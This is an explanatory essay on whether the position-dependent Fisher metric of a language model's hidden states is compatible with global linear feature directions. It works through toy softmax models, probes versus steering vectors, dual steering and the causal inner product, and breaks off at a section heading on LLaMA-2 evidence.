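# Whether a position-dependent metric on hidden states is compatible with global linear feature directions

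## What the question is and the geometry it needs

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a neural network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. The concept might be whether a text is in English or French, or whether the person it describes is male or female. The idea goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that a network learns for single words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", so the same direction seemed to mark the difference in both pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the phrase, and counts 447 new papers that used it in 2025.

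If the hypothesis holds globally for some concept, meaning that the concept has the same direction in every text, then a researcher can detect the concept with one formula and change it by adding one vector. Much of the work on interpreting and controlling language models assumes this. But a direction seems to be geometric, and in the geometry that best matches what a language model does, the length of a step between hidden states and the angle between two steps depend on the text the model has just read. The question is whether a concept can keep one direction across all contexts when lengths and angles vary.

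The question concerns concepts that appear linear in at least some models, such as gender, verb tense and the language of a text. It excludes concepts like the days of the week, which models arrange in a circle. That circle is a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is a direction.

### A model with four words

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, its context, the model computes a hidden state at every layer and every token position: a vector h of d numbers. Write λ for the final hidden state, the one just before the output. The model also stores an unembedding vector γ_y for each token y in its vocabulary. The product λ·γ_y is the token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

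P(y | λ) = exp(λ·γ_y − A(λ)), where A(λ) = log Σ exp(λ·γ_y′), summed over all tokens y′.

The term A(λ) does nothing except make the probabilities add up to one.

Even GPT-2 Small has d = 768, but two dimensions and four tokens are enough to show the problem. In this example, the tokens are "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", which *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses to illustrate two concepts that can vary independently. Their unembedding vectors are (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), so the first coordinate represents male or female and the second represents English or French.

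A(λ) cancels in a ratio of two probabilities, so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are λ·(γ_queen − γ_king) = 2λ₁, and the log-odds of "reine" against "roi" are also 2λ₁. Adding the vector (c, 0) to λ raises both by 2c at every λ and leaves the odds of French against English unchanged, so this feature direction is global.

### A vector that is added and a probe that reads

The word "direction" can refer to a steering vector or a probe. One adds a steering vector, like (c, 0) above, to a hidden state to change a concept. A probe is a linear function that reads a concept off a hidden state λ. It computes β·λ, which a logistic curve converts into the probability that the concept is present. Park, Choe and Veitch call these the intervention and measurement senses of linear representation. They add a third, the subspace sense, in which differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "reine"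 minus "roi" all lie along one line. They prove that if the differences share a line, the same line supplies a probe that works in every context.

In the four-word model, the steering vector for male-to-female and the probe are both (1, 0) up to scale, but only because of the choice of coordinates. A probe is a covector, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that covectors and vectors follow different rules when the coordinates change. Researchers routinely add a probe's weights to a hidden state, which Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call a type mismatch in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. The code runs without error because both are stored as arrays of d numbers.

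A probe is like the contour lines on a map of a hill, which determine how much height any given walk gains. The steepest way up is a vector, and it is undefined until we can compare the lengths of steps in different directions. A metric lets us do this by assigning lengths and angles to small steps at each point. If a symmetric, invertible matrix M represents the metric, so that a small step δ has squared length δᵀMδ, then the steepest step for the probe β points along M⁻¹β. Setting M to the identity matrix gives β itself, which is the Euclidean choice people make when they steer with a probe's own weights. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *FishBack* that which M to use "is the entire question".

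### What a small step costs

One natural candidate for M comes from the model's own predictions. The KL divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the average, under P, of log P(y) − log Q(y). It is zero when the two agree and grows as they come apart; with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Take a step δ from λ to λ + δ. The softmax formula gives, for each token,

log P(y | λ) − log P(y | λ + δ) = A(λ + δ) − A(λ) − δ·γ_y.

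Average this over the tokens under P(· | λ), and the result is

KL = A(λ + δ) − A(λ) − δ·E[γ | λ].

The gradient of A at λ is E[γ | λ], the average unembedding vector under the model's prediction. The last term therefore cancels the first-order part of A(λ + δ) − A(λ) exactly, as it must, since KL has its minimum of zero at δ = 0. What remains begins at second order, with the matrix of second derivatives of A. To find that matrix, differentiate E[γ | λ] once more. Each probability P(y | λ) changes at the rate P(y | λ)(γ_y − E[γ | λ]), and summing these changes against γ_y gives a covariance:

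KL ≈ ½ δᵀH(λ)δ, with H(λ) = Cov[γ | λ].

H is the Fisher metric of the output distribution. A step δ changes token y's logit by δ·γ_y, and the squared length δᵀHδ is the variance of that change over tokens drawn from the output distribution. A step that raises every token's logit by the same amount has length zero, because adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output.

Statisticians define Fisher information as the covariance of the score, the gradient of the log-probability, and this definition gives the same matrix. For softmax, the score of token y is γ_y − E[γ | λ]. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) uses this definition and writes the covariance in matrix notation as Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where the rows of W are the unembedding vectors and p is the list of token probabilities.

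For the four words the calculation takes one line. The predicted word's first coordinate is +1 or −1, with mean tanh λ₁ and hence variance 1 − tanh²λ₁ = sech²λ₁. The second coordinate behaves likewise and is independent of the first. So

H(λ) = diag(sech²λ₁, sech²λ₂).

The function sech² equals 1 at zero and falls quickly towards 0 on either side, so the length of a step depends on where it starts. A one-unit step along the first axis from λ₁ = 0 raises the probability of a female word from 50% to 88%, a KL divergence of 0.43 nats. The same step from λ₁ = 3 raises it from 99.8% to 99.97%, a KL divergence of 0.003 nats. Both steps raise the log-odds by exactly 2.

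(The quadratic formula is for small steps. At the origin it predicts 0.5 nats for the unit step, against the true 0.43. For a step of 0.1 it predicts 0.00500, and the truth is 0.00499.)

A metric is anisotropic at a point if it is more sensitive to some directions than others, and position-dependent if its matrix changes from one point to another. Only position dependence poses a problem for global directions. At λ = (2, 0), the matrix is roughly diag(0.07, 1), so a step along the second axis changes the prediction far more than an equal step along the first. If the matrix were diag(0.07, 1) at every λ, the metric would still be very anisotropic, but it would be constant.

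### Why Euclidean length is arbitrary

A model's predictions do not single out Euclidean length as the metric to use, so a position-dependent metric is worth considering even though Euclidean length is available and the same everywhere. Park, Choe and Veitch give the argument for the final layer. For any invertible matrix B, replacing every λ by Bλ and every unembedding vector γ_y by (B⁻¹)ᵀγ_y leaves the product λ·γ_y unchanged. Every logit and probability therefore stays the same, and since training depends only on the probabilities, it does not favor the old coordinates over the new.

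Try it on the four words with a shear:

λ′ = (λ₁ + λ₂, λ₂) and γ′ = (γ₁, γ₂ − γ₁).

Multiplying out λ′·γ′ gives λ₁γ₁ + λ₂γ₂, as before. The male-to-female steering vector (1, 0) is still (1, 0) in the new coordinates, but the English-to-French vector (0, 1) has become (1, 1). The Euclidean cosine between them has changed from 0 to 0.71. A finding that gender and language are perpendicular would therefore hold for the first model but not for the second, even though the two models make identical predictions.

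Lengths and angles under the Fisher metric stay the same after this change of coordinates. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) gives the general rule for Fisher information under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, which here becomes H = BᵀH′B. The new length of the transformed step, (Bδ)ᵀH′(Bδ), therefore equals the old one, δᵀHδ. In the sheared model at the origin, the covariance matrix of the new unembedding vectors has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Under that matrix, (1, 0) and (1, 1) both have length 1, and they are still perpendicular because their product is 0.

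The shear also makes the steering vector and the probe differ. The probe for male-to-female has to return λ₁, so its weights in the new coordinates are (1, −1), while the steering vector remains (1, 0). If someone steers the original model by adding the probe's weights, they add (1, 0), which changes only gender. In the sheared model they add (1, −1), which is (2, −1) in the original coordinates. This doubles the gender change and also pushes from French towards English. The two models give the same outputs before steering, but the same steering method affects them differently. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only conversion of probes into vectors that respects every invertible linear change of coordinates sends every probe to zero. A useful conversion therefore needs additional structure, such as an inner product.

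*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) studies models that assign the same next-token probabilities in every context. Earlier work had shown that an invertible linear map connects the representations of two such models when they have the same dimension d and when the hidden states and the differences between unembedding vectors each span the whole space. *All or None* extends this result to models of different dimensions. Under the spanning conditions, then, the next-token probabilities determine the representations up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can shear or stretch the space, so right angles may be lost, but straight lines stay straight and parallel differences stay parallel.

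Yao and colleagues accept that Euclidean lengths in a trained network are facts about its particular set of numbers. But they argue that a quantity that differs between two descriptions of the same function is a property of the parameters and the training run that produced them. To make a more general claim, a researcher has to show that the quantity is stable across seeds and runs, which Yao and colleagues remark is rarely done.

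There is also a reason to choose the Fisher metric over other invariant metrics. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, cites Chentsov's theorem that, up to an overall scale, it is the only metric on probability distributions that is unchanged by every transformation preserving statistical information. Picozzi also tested the invariance argument by randomly distorting the activation coordinates of real models in ways that left their behaviour unchanged. As the distortion grew, agreement between models fell steadily when measured with activation distances, while agreement between their output geometries stayed constant to machine precision.

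### The same metric at earlier layers

So far everything has happened at λ. The softmax theory of linear representations, as Lee and colleagues point out, covers only this last layer, whereas people who steer models nearly always intervene further upstream. The Fisher metric needs one more step to get there. If J is the Jacobian of the layers in between, the matrix of partial derivatives of λ with respect to h, then a small change δh moves λ by about Jδh. Substituting this into ½ δᵀHδ gives

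KL ≈ ½ δhᵀG(h)δh, with G(h) = JᵀHJ.

This is the pullback metric. The layers in between are far from linear, but their curvature adds no correction of the same order, because it is multiplied by the first derivative of KL, which is zero at the starting point. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Jacobian Scopes*, where they use the same formula to trace predictions back to input tokens.

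Measurements also support the formula. Picozzi compared predicted with measured KL divergence for small perturbations at three depths in 11 models of 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, making 99 measurements in all. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with no fitted constant. This is good evidence that G correctly predicts the divergence caused by small perturbations. The measurements don't cover large steps, which require adding up lengths along a path, as Zhang (2025) notes in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*.

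Zhang cautions that if moving in some direction leaves the prediction unchanged, that direction has length zero, and H or G is a metric only in a loose sense. The matrix then has no inverse, so the formula M⁻¹β has to be modified, usually by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to M.

At an earlier layer, the metric can vary because H changes with the prediction and because J changes with the input to the later layers. How much each changes in real models is an empirical question.

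### Ten neutral words

The four-word model is a slightly too favorable case because its metric stretches and shrinks the two axes but keeps them perpendicular at every point. Even in this model, the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) depends on λ. Real vocabularies consist mostly of words unrelated to the concept, so we add ten neutral tokens, all with unembedding vector (0, 0). Their logits are zero in every context.

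Let m be the total probability of the four original words, m = 4 cosh λ₁ cosh λ₂ / (4 cosh λ₁ cosh λ₂ + 10), and write t₁ and t₂ for tanh λ₁ and tanh λ₂. Working out the covariance again gives

H₁₁ = m(1 − m t₁²), H₂₂ = m(1 − m t₂²), H₁₂ = m(1 − m) t₁t₂.

The off-diagonal entry is new. At three positions the numbers are as follows.

| Position λ | Probability m of the four words | H₁₁ and H₂₂ | H₁₂ | Fisher cosine between the axes |
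|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| (1, −1) | 0.49 | 0.35 | −0.14 | −0.41 |

The cosine of the angle between the two steps is H₁₂ / √(H₁₁H₂₂). At the origin, a small step along either axis moves probability among the four words without changing the probabilities of the ten neutral ones. The two steps have no effect in common, so the angle between them is 90 degrees. At (1, 1), the model already favours "reine". A small step towards either female or French makes "reine" even more likely and takes some of the extra probability from the neutral words. The two steps now share part of their effect, so the angle between them falls to about 66 degrees.

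The log-odds, meanwhile, have not noticed the new words. "Queen" against "king" is still 2λ₁ at every position.

### The puzzle

A global direction is one vector, or one probe, that works for a concept in every context, up to scale. The fourteen-word model has a global probe for male-to-female, β = (1, 0). The vector (1, 0) is also a global steering vector, at least if success means raising the log-odds of female against male without changing those of French against English. But the step that changes the probe's reading by a given small amount with the least KL divergence is along H(λ)⁻¹β, the metric's conversion of the probe into a vector. This direction varies with context. Up to scale, it is (1, 0) at the origin, (1, −0.41) at (1, 1) and (1, 0.41) at (1, −1). At (1, 1), the step that makes the next word more female also moves back slightly towards English, which partly offsets the neutral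 words' loss of probability.

The question is whether a concept can still have one direction that works at every hidden state if the metric that reflects a model's behaviour varies with the hidden state. If it can, the next question is whether that direction is a vector, a probe, or a matched pair of the two.

There are four views on whether the two are compatible. The first is that a direction needs no metric, because adding vectors and reading probes use only straight lines and linear functions. Changing lengths and angles would then leave global directions unchanged. The second is that relating probes to vectors does require a metric, but one fixed metric is enough. This could be the causal inner product that Park, Choe and Veitch propose, under which independent concepts are perpendicular, or an average of the Fisher metric over many contexts. The third is that a concept has a vector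 at each hidden state, and comparing two of these vectors requires a connection, which is a rule for when vectors at neighbouring points count as the same. Applying this rule along a path carries a vector from one context to another. The fourth is that linear structure is a local approximation, good within regions where the metric is nearly constant but unreliable from one region to another.

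## The view that a direction needs straight lines but no distance

On the first view, a varying metric is compatible with global directions because adding vectors and reading probes don't use the metric. This holds exactly at the final layer, where adding v to the hidden state changes the log-odds between any two tokens by v·(γ₁ − γ₀). This expression contains neither λ nor H, so the change is the same in every context, however much the metric varies.

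The probabilities tell the same story. Adding v gives

P(y | λ + v) = P(y | λ) exp(v·γ_y) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each token has a multiplier, exp(v·γ_y), that doesn't depend on the context. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the same pattern in a simplified language model, where steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)) before rescaling, and M(z) depends only on the token and the concept. Only the ratios between multipliers matter. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, subtracting one constant vector from every unembedding vector leaves the output distribution unchanged.

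How far the prediction moves, however, depends on the context. In the four-word model, a unit step along the first axis produces about 155 times as much KL divergence from λ₁ = 0 as from λ₁ = 3, because at λ₁ = 3 the male words have hardly any probability left to lose. This is consistent with the first view, because the direction fixes the change in log-odds and the metric measures how much that change affects the prediction.

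Yao and colleagues make a similar point about the hypothesis in general. They find that three common formulations of it do not intrinsically require an inner product: a constant offset between paired hidden states, a linear readout, and a weighted sum of feature vectors. Each formulation still holds after an invertible linear change of coordinates, even one that also shifts the origin.

On their account, researchers introduce the metric when they gather evidence about directions. Computing the cosine between two steering vectors requires an inner product. So does principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, but taking the difference between two class means does not. Fitting a probe can also introduce a metric, because the usual penalty on squared weights favors short weight vectors, and which vectors are short depends on the coordinates.

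Whether a metric is needed can depend on how a vector is used. Yao and colleagues discuss the work of Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Arditi and colleagues add this vector to hidden states, which needs no metric. They also project it out, which does need one, because how much of h lies along a vector depends on which directions are perpendicular to it.

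### Two kinds of straight line

Park, Nief and colleagues describe a geometry in which the varying metric and the straight lines come from a single function, the log-normalizer A, which is convex (its graph curves upwards). The KL divergence from the prediction P_λ to another prediction P_λ′ is the gap at λ′ between this graph and its tangent at λ. For any convex function, this gap is called the Bregman divergence.

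The gradient of A also gives every hidden state a second set of coordinates:

φ(λ) = ∇A(λ) = E[γ | λ].

This is the dual map. When A is strictly convex, λ and φ determine each other, so either can identify a prediction. In the four-word model, φ = (tanh λ₁, tanh λ₂), so λ can be any point in the plane, but φ always lies inside the square whose corners correspond to the four words.

Two sets of coordinates give two kinds of straight line between a pair of hidden states λ₀ and λ₁. The primal line is λ_t = (1 − t)λ₀ + tλ₁. The dual line is φ_t = (1 − t)φ(λ₀) + tφ(λ₁), which is usually a curve in the λ coordinates. Along the primal line, the output probabilities are a weighted geometric mean of the two endpoint distributions, rescaled to add up to one. Along the dual line, they are as close as the model can get to the ordinary weighted average.

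Suppose one context favors "Paris", another favors "Berlin", and both leave some probability for "the".

| Token | First context | Second context | Primal midpoint | Dual midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.405 |
| "Berlin" | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.405 |
| "the" | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

Park, Nief and colleagues compare the primal midpoint to a logical AND, because it favors what both contexts allow, and the dual midpoint to an OR, because it keeps whatever either context allows. They also see this in real models. In an image-and-text model, a picture of a black-and-white dog is much more probable halfway along the primal line from "a black dog" to "a white dog" than at either end.

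They also prove where the difference comes from. The primal point minimizes the weighted sum of KL(P ‖ P₀) and KL(P ‖ P₁), which heavily penalizes giving probability to tokens that either endpoint rules out. The dual point minimizes the same sum with the arguments reversed, which penalizes ruling out tokens that either endpoint allows. (The dual midpoint in the table is an exact average because three tokens in two dimensions can realize every distribution. A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so the average may be out of reach, and the dual point is then the closest distribution the model can produce.)

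Both kinds of line are straight globally. *Monte Carlo Information Geometry* (2018) explains that a strictly convex function such as A defines two affine coordinate systems, each of which covers the whole space. Information geometers call such a space dually flat, and *Minimization of Functions on Dually Flat Spaces Using Geodesic Descent* (2025) gives exponential families, which include softmax distributions, as an important example. "Flat" describes the two coordinate systems, and the Fisher metric can still vary from point to point.

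*Bregman-Wasserstein divergence* (2023) notes that, under the metric, neither kind of straight line is a shortest path unless the generating function is quadratic. Similarly, a ship that holds a constant compass bearing follows a straight line on a Mercator map, although an inch of the map covers fewer miles near Greenland than at the equator. The bearing means the same thing throughout the voyage, but the route is usually not the shortest.

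The Fisher metric H connects the two grids because it is the derivative of φ with respect to λ, so a small step Δλ changes φ by H(λ)Δλ. If H were constant, φ would be a linear function of λ plus a constant, and the two kinds of line would coincide. *Attention Implements the Fisher Geometry of Exponential Families* proves a related result for attention layers that perform Bayesian inference. In these layers, a single globally shared quadratic metric exists exactly when the dual potential, the counterpart of A in the φ coordinates, is quadratic.

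For a softmax over a finite vocabulary, H can't be constant unless it is zero. If H were constant and nonzero, φ would change linearly with λ and grow without limit, but φ is an average of finitely many unembedding vectors, so it is bounded. Every softmax output layer that can change its predictions therefore has a position-dependent metric, whatever its training, and also has exact linear log-odds. This is the best argument for the first view, because the two properties always occur together in these layers and so are compatible.

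### Adding a probe where it belongs

However, probes and steering vectors are different types of object. The simplest example of a probe is the difference γ₁ − γ₀, whose product with λ gives the log-odds of two tokens. This is a difference of unembedding vectors, and φ is an average of unembedding vectors, so it makes sense to add a probe β to φ but not to λ.

The error is easy to miss because adding β to λ always raises the probe's reading β·λ. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses this fact to calculate, for each input, the smallest strength that brings a probe to a target probability. But adding a suitable multiple of any vector v with β·v > 0 can bring the reading to the same target. In GPT-2 Small, fixing the reading leaves 767 degrees of freedom, and the probe alone doesn't determine which step to take.

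Choosing one requires saying what should stay the same. Park, Nief and colleagues treat steering as finding the hidden state λ closest to the starting point λ₀ among those with β·λ = c, where c is the target reading. If "closest" refers to Euclidean distance, the solution is λ₀ plus a multiple of β. Their dual steering theorem gives the solution for KL divergence.

The theorem's first part is about geometry. If some λ′ minimizes KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) among the hidden states with β·λ = c, then

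φ(λ′) = φ(λ₀) + tβ for some number t.

The proof starts from the divergence as a function of λ, which is A(λ) − φ(λ₀)·λ plus a constant, so its gradient is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum, a small move that keeps the reading at c can't reduce the divergence. The gradient's product with every v satisfying β·v = 0 must therefore be zero, which means the gradient is a multiple of β. The proof uses no inner product and holds for any β, whether or not β is a good probe for anything.

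The second part says what dual steering preserves. It divides the vocabulary into pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral tokens such as "friend". A distribution is concept-factorizable if one set of odds governs every pair. The probability of "mother" is then the probability of the concept "female" times the probability of the shared meaning "parent". Write P^W for the distribution over the concept's two values and P^Z for the off-target distribution, which covers the shared meanings and the neutral tokens. Substituting these into the KL divergence gives

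KL(P₀ ‖ P) = m₀ KL(P₀^W ‖ P^W) + KL(P₀^Z ‖ P^Z),

where m₀ is the total probability of the paired tokens before steering. If the probe is perfect, meaning that P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β·λ + b) at every λ (σ is the logistic function), then all hidden states with β·λ = c have the same P^W. The first term is then constant among the candidates, so the step with the least total divergence is also the step with the least off-target divergence.

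These assumptions are demanding. Factorizability requires the log-odds of "mother" against "father" to equal those of "aunt" against "uncle", and each is the product of λ with a difference of unembedding vectors. For the guarantee to hold at every target c, these differences must be equal in length as well as direction. Park, Nief and colleagues use more than 300 token pairs in their language-model experiments, and training is unlikely to have made all the differences for a concept identical.

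They acknowledge that the perfect probe is a strict requirement, and their own measurements show that real probes don't meet it. Hidden states produced by dual steering typically had a lower concept probability than natural hidden states with the same probe reading, so the reading doesn't determine the probability. Dual steering may still help when the assumptions fail, but that has to be tested by experiment. Because the theorem assumes a global probe, it isn't evidence that real concepts have one.

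### One probe, many steering vectors

For a small step, dual steering means choosing Δλ so that φ changes by εβ. Since φ changes by HΔλ, the step is εH(λ)⁻¹β, whose direction varied with context in the fourteen-word model. That model satisfies both of the theorem's assumptions, so we can also use it to see what dual steering does over a longer distance. We can start at λ = (1, 1), where "reine" is the most likely of the four royal words, and raise λ₁ to 2 by each method.

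| | Start | Adding (1, 0) | Dual steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0.65) |
| Female share of the royal words | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| French share of the royal words | 88% | 88% | 79% |
| Total probability of the royal words | 49% | 70% | 65% |
| Off-target KL divergence (nats) | | 0.097 | 0.068 |

Dual steering reduces the off-target divergence by about 30%, as with a small step, by moving towards English. When it starts from (1, −1), where "queen" is the most likely royal word, it moves towards French instead and ends at (2, −0.65).

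Dual steering did not obviously do better here. Someone who asked only for a change of gender might object that it lowered the French share from 88% to 79%, whereas adding (1, 0) left it unchanged. The fixed vector preserves the log-odds of French against English, so by that standard it is a global steering vector and needs no metric. Dual steering instead keeps the off-target distribution as a whole close to where it was, and no single vector does that best in every context.

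Park, Nief and colleagues argue for the second standard because logit differences are not probabilities. A vector may leave the logit difference between "king" and "King" unchanged but still change the probabilities of both words a great deal by changing other logits.

There is a simpler reason why a fixed vector can't meet the second standard, and it doesn't depend on the choice of KL divergence. An ideal intervention might add 2 to the log-odds of female against male and leave the probability of every neutral word unchanged. It would then multiply the probability of female words by 1.76 if the female share starts at 50%, but by only 1.002 if it starts at 99.8%. A fixed vector at the final layer has fixed multipliers, up to a common rescaling, so it can't raise female words relative to neutral ones by 76% in one context and 0.2% in another. It can get the odds within each pair right in every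 context, but not while also keeping the probabilities of neutral words unchanged.

How much does it cost to use one vector anyway? Wang and colleagues derive a formula for small steps. Applied to the final layer, it says that a fixed vector v costs

(vᵀHv)(βᵀH⁻¹β) / (β·v)²

times as much KL divergence as the best step with the same effect on the probe. In the fourteen-word model with v = (1, 0), this ratio is 1 at the origin and 1.21 at (1, 1). A penalty of 21% hardly rules out a global steering vector. Its size in a real model depends on how much H changes between contexts, which is an empirical matter.

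A steering vector can also be of the right type from the start. The average difference between the hidden states for "He is the" and "She is the" is a difference of λ's, so adding it to λ is legitimate. Park, Nief and colleagues ask whether a mirror-image guarantee holds when such a vector δ is used as a probe on φ. Among the λ's with a given value of δ·φ, λ₀ + tδ still minimizes the divergence with its arguments reversed, KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ₀). But in the reversed decomposition, the paired tokens' total probability after steering replaces m₀. This total varies among the candidate λ's, so a step can reduce the total divergence by moving probability from the pairs to unrelated words. The off-target guarantee therefore fails, except where the pairs' total probability stays roughly constant.

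Dual steering uses H⁻¹β, which may not exist. If the model gives all its probability to "father" and "uncle", the covariance of the unembedding vectors contains only the difference between those two, so the formula has no variation from "father" to "mother" to use. Geometrically, φ has reached the edge of the region that averages of unembedding vectors can occupy. The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix (0.005 in the experiments of Park, Nief and colleagues), which pushes the prediction towards less certain distributions until the concept varies again. But the identity matrix is the Euclidean metric, the arbitrary choice that dual steering was meant to avoid. Where the model is nearly certain of the next token, that metric strongly influences the first few steps.

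### Earlier layers

One objection is that people rarely steer at the final layer. The remaining layers map an earlier hidden state h to λ = f(h), where f is nonlinear. The log-odds of two tokens are f(h)·(γ₁ − γ₀), so adding a fixed v to h can change them by different amounts in different contexts.

This affects the probe as well as the steering vector. For a small step δh, the reading β·λ changes by q·δh, where q = Jᵀβ and J is the Jacobian of f. Wang and colleagues call q the pulled-back probe. Since J depends on the context, so does q. Their optimal steering direction is G⁻¹q, with a pseudoinverse where G has no inverse. It reduces to H⁻¹β when no layers remain. At the final layer one probe β could serve every context, but the exact argument doesn't provide even a shared probe at earlier layers.

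The objection succeeds against the exact version of the first view. What remains is an empirical claim, that a fixed vector at an earlier layer shifts the log-odds of a concept by about the same amount whatever the context. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide some evidence for this. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements that fit a persona, such as a psychopathic or a narcissistic one. They varied the number N of example answers in the prompt, up to 128, and the strength m of a steering vector. They then fitted the formula

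log-odds of the persona's answer = a·m + b + cN^(1−α),

where a, b, c and α are constants for each persona. The steering term a·m doesn't depend on the number of examples, as the first view would predict. Across five personas, the predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior at steering strengths held out from the fit.

This linearity is more interesting than the kind softmax guarantees. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. A fixed vector added at the final layer shifts the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" equally on every question, so it would make the persona's answer more likely on one half and less likely on the other. The vector that Bigelow and colleagues added at an earlier layer made the persona's answer more likely across the whole set. The later layers must have used the same vector to favor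 "Yes" on some questions and "No" on others, which a linear map from h to λ could not have done. This nonlinearity invalidates the exact argument, but it also allows one vector to represent a concept more abstract than a pair of tokens.

The effect on the log-odds was roughly linear only up to a certain steering strength. Steering typically worked at one layer or a few, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. The most important limit for this question is that Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts. An average can rise steadily with m even if the vector has a strong effect in some contexts and a weak or opposite effect in others. Their result is therefore good evidence that a fixed vector has a regular effect on average, but weaker evidence that it has the same effect in each context.

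The distinction between probes and steering vectors also matters at earlier layers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested it in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They built a continuous range of directions for truthfulness and another for sentiment. Each range started with the difference between the two class means, which people commonly use for steering, and increasingly corrected it for the variation within each class, a standard statistical method for separating classes. They compared the steering effects at a fixed average KL divergence on neutral sentences, so that no direction would seem more effective just because it disturbed the model more.

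In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. Its exact location was less consistent. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matched texts for probing and steering.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models using linear maps fitted on neutral text. A steering vector is transferred from model A to model B by applying the map from A to B. A probe is transferred by applying the transpose of the map from B to A, because using it on B means first mapping B's hidden states into A's space. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance. Transferred mean differences kept less of their steering effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, though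 nine pairs were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance.

They used the same directions for all inputs and measured side effects as an average over neutral text. Their results therefore support treating a probe and a steering vector as different objects at the layers where people steer, but don't show whether the steering vector has to change with the context.

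## The view that one fixed or averaged metric is enough

On the second view, turning a probe β into a steering vector requires a metric, but the same metric works in every context. If the metric M is constant, each global probe β has one global steering vector, M⁻¹β. The difficulty is choosing M. Researchers have taken it from the vocabulary or from an average over contexts.

### The causal inner product

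Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a fixed metric in detail in 2023. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same. Male–female and English–French are separable because every combination has a word ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). English–French and English–Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once. A causal inner product is any inner product that makes separable concepts perpendicular.

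This condition is enough to match probes with steering vectors. An ideal steering vector v for a concept W raises the log-odds of W without changing those of any separable concept Z, so β_W·v > 0 and β_Z·v = 0. If d − 1 concepts are separable from W and their probes, together with β_W, span the whole space, only one direction v meets all these conditions. Under a causal inner product, the function ⟨β_W, ·⟩ is also positive on β_W and zero on every β_Z, so the vector that represents it must point in the same direction as v.

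Finding such an inner product concept by concept would take thousands of concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch instead make an assumption about words. If we draw a token uniformly from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In symbols, v_W·γ and v_Z·γ are uncorrelated, so v_Wᵀ Cov(γ) v_Z = 0. Take d mutually separable concepts. Both β_W and Cov(γ)v_W have a product of zero with the steering vectors of all the other concepts, and only one direction has that property. So Cov(γ)v_W is a multiple of β_W, and

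v_W ∝ Cov(γ)⁻¹β_W.

This is M⁻¹β with M = Cov(γ). (The causal inner product itself has the matrix Cov(γ)⁻¹, because it compares probes, whereas M measures steps between hidden states.)

In the sheared four-word model, the covariance of the unembedding vectors has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The formula turns the male-to-female probe (1, −1) into (1, 0) and the English-to-French probe (0, 1) into (1, 1). These are the correct steering vectors, unlike the probes' own weights.

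One can also build the inner product into the coordinates by multiplying unembedding vectors by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) and hidden states by Cov(γ)^(1/2). This leaves the logits unchanged and makes each probe coincide with its steering vector. Statisticians call this whitening because the covariance of the new unembedding vectors is the identity matrix. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the causal inner product to put tokens and contexts into one space.

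Causal separability fixes which concepts are perpendicular but leaves d numbers in the inner product free (4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B). Park, Choe and Veitch say they have no principle for choosing among the options, and they take the simplest. In the original four-word model, every metric diag(a, b) with positive a and b makes gender and language perpendicular and turns the probe (1, 0) into a multiple of itself. The choice of a and b changes the direction only of mixed probes such as (1, 1), which becomes (1/a, 1/b). The Fisher metric of that model, diag(sech²λ₁, sech²λ₂), has this form at every position, so the two numbers that separability leaves free are exactly the ones that vary with context.

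### Evidence from LLaMA-2

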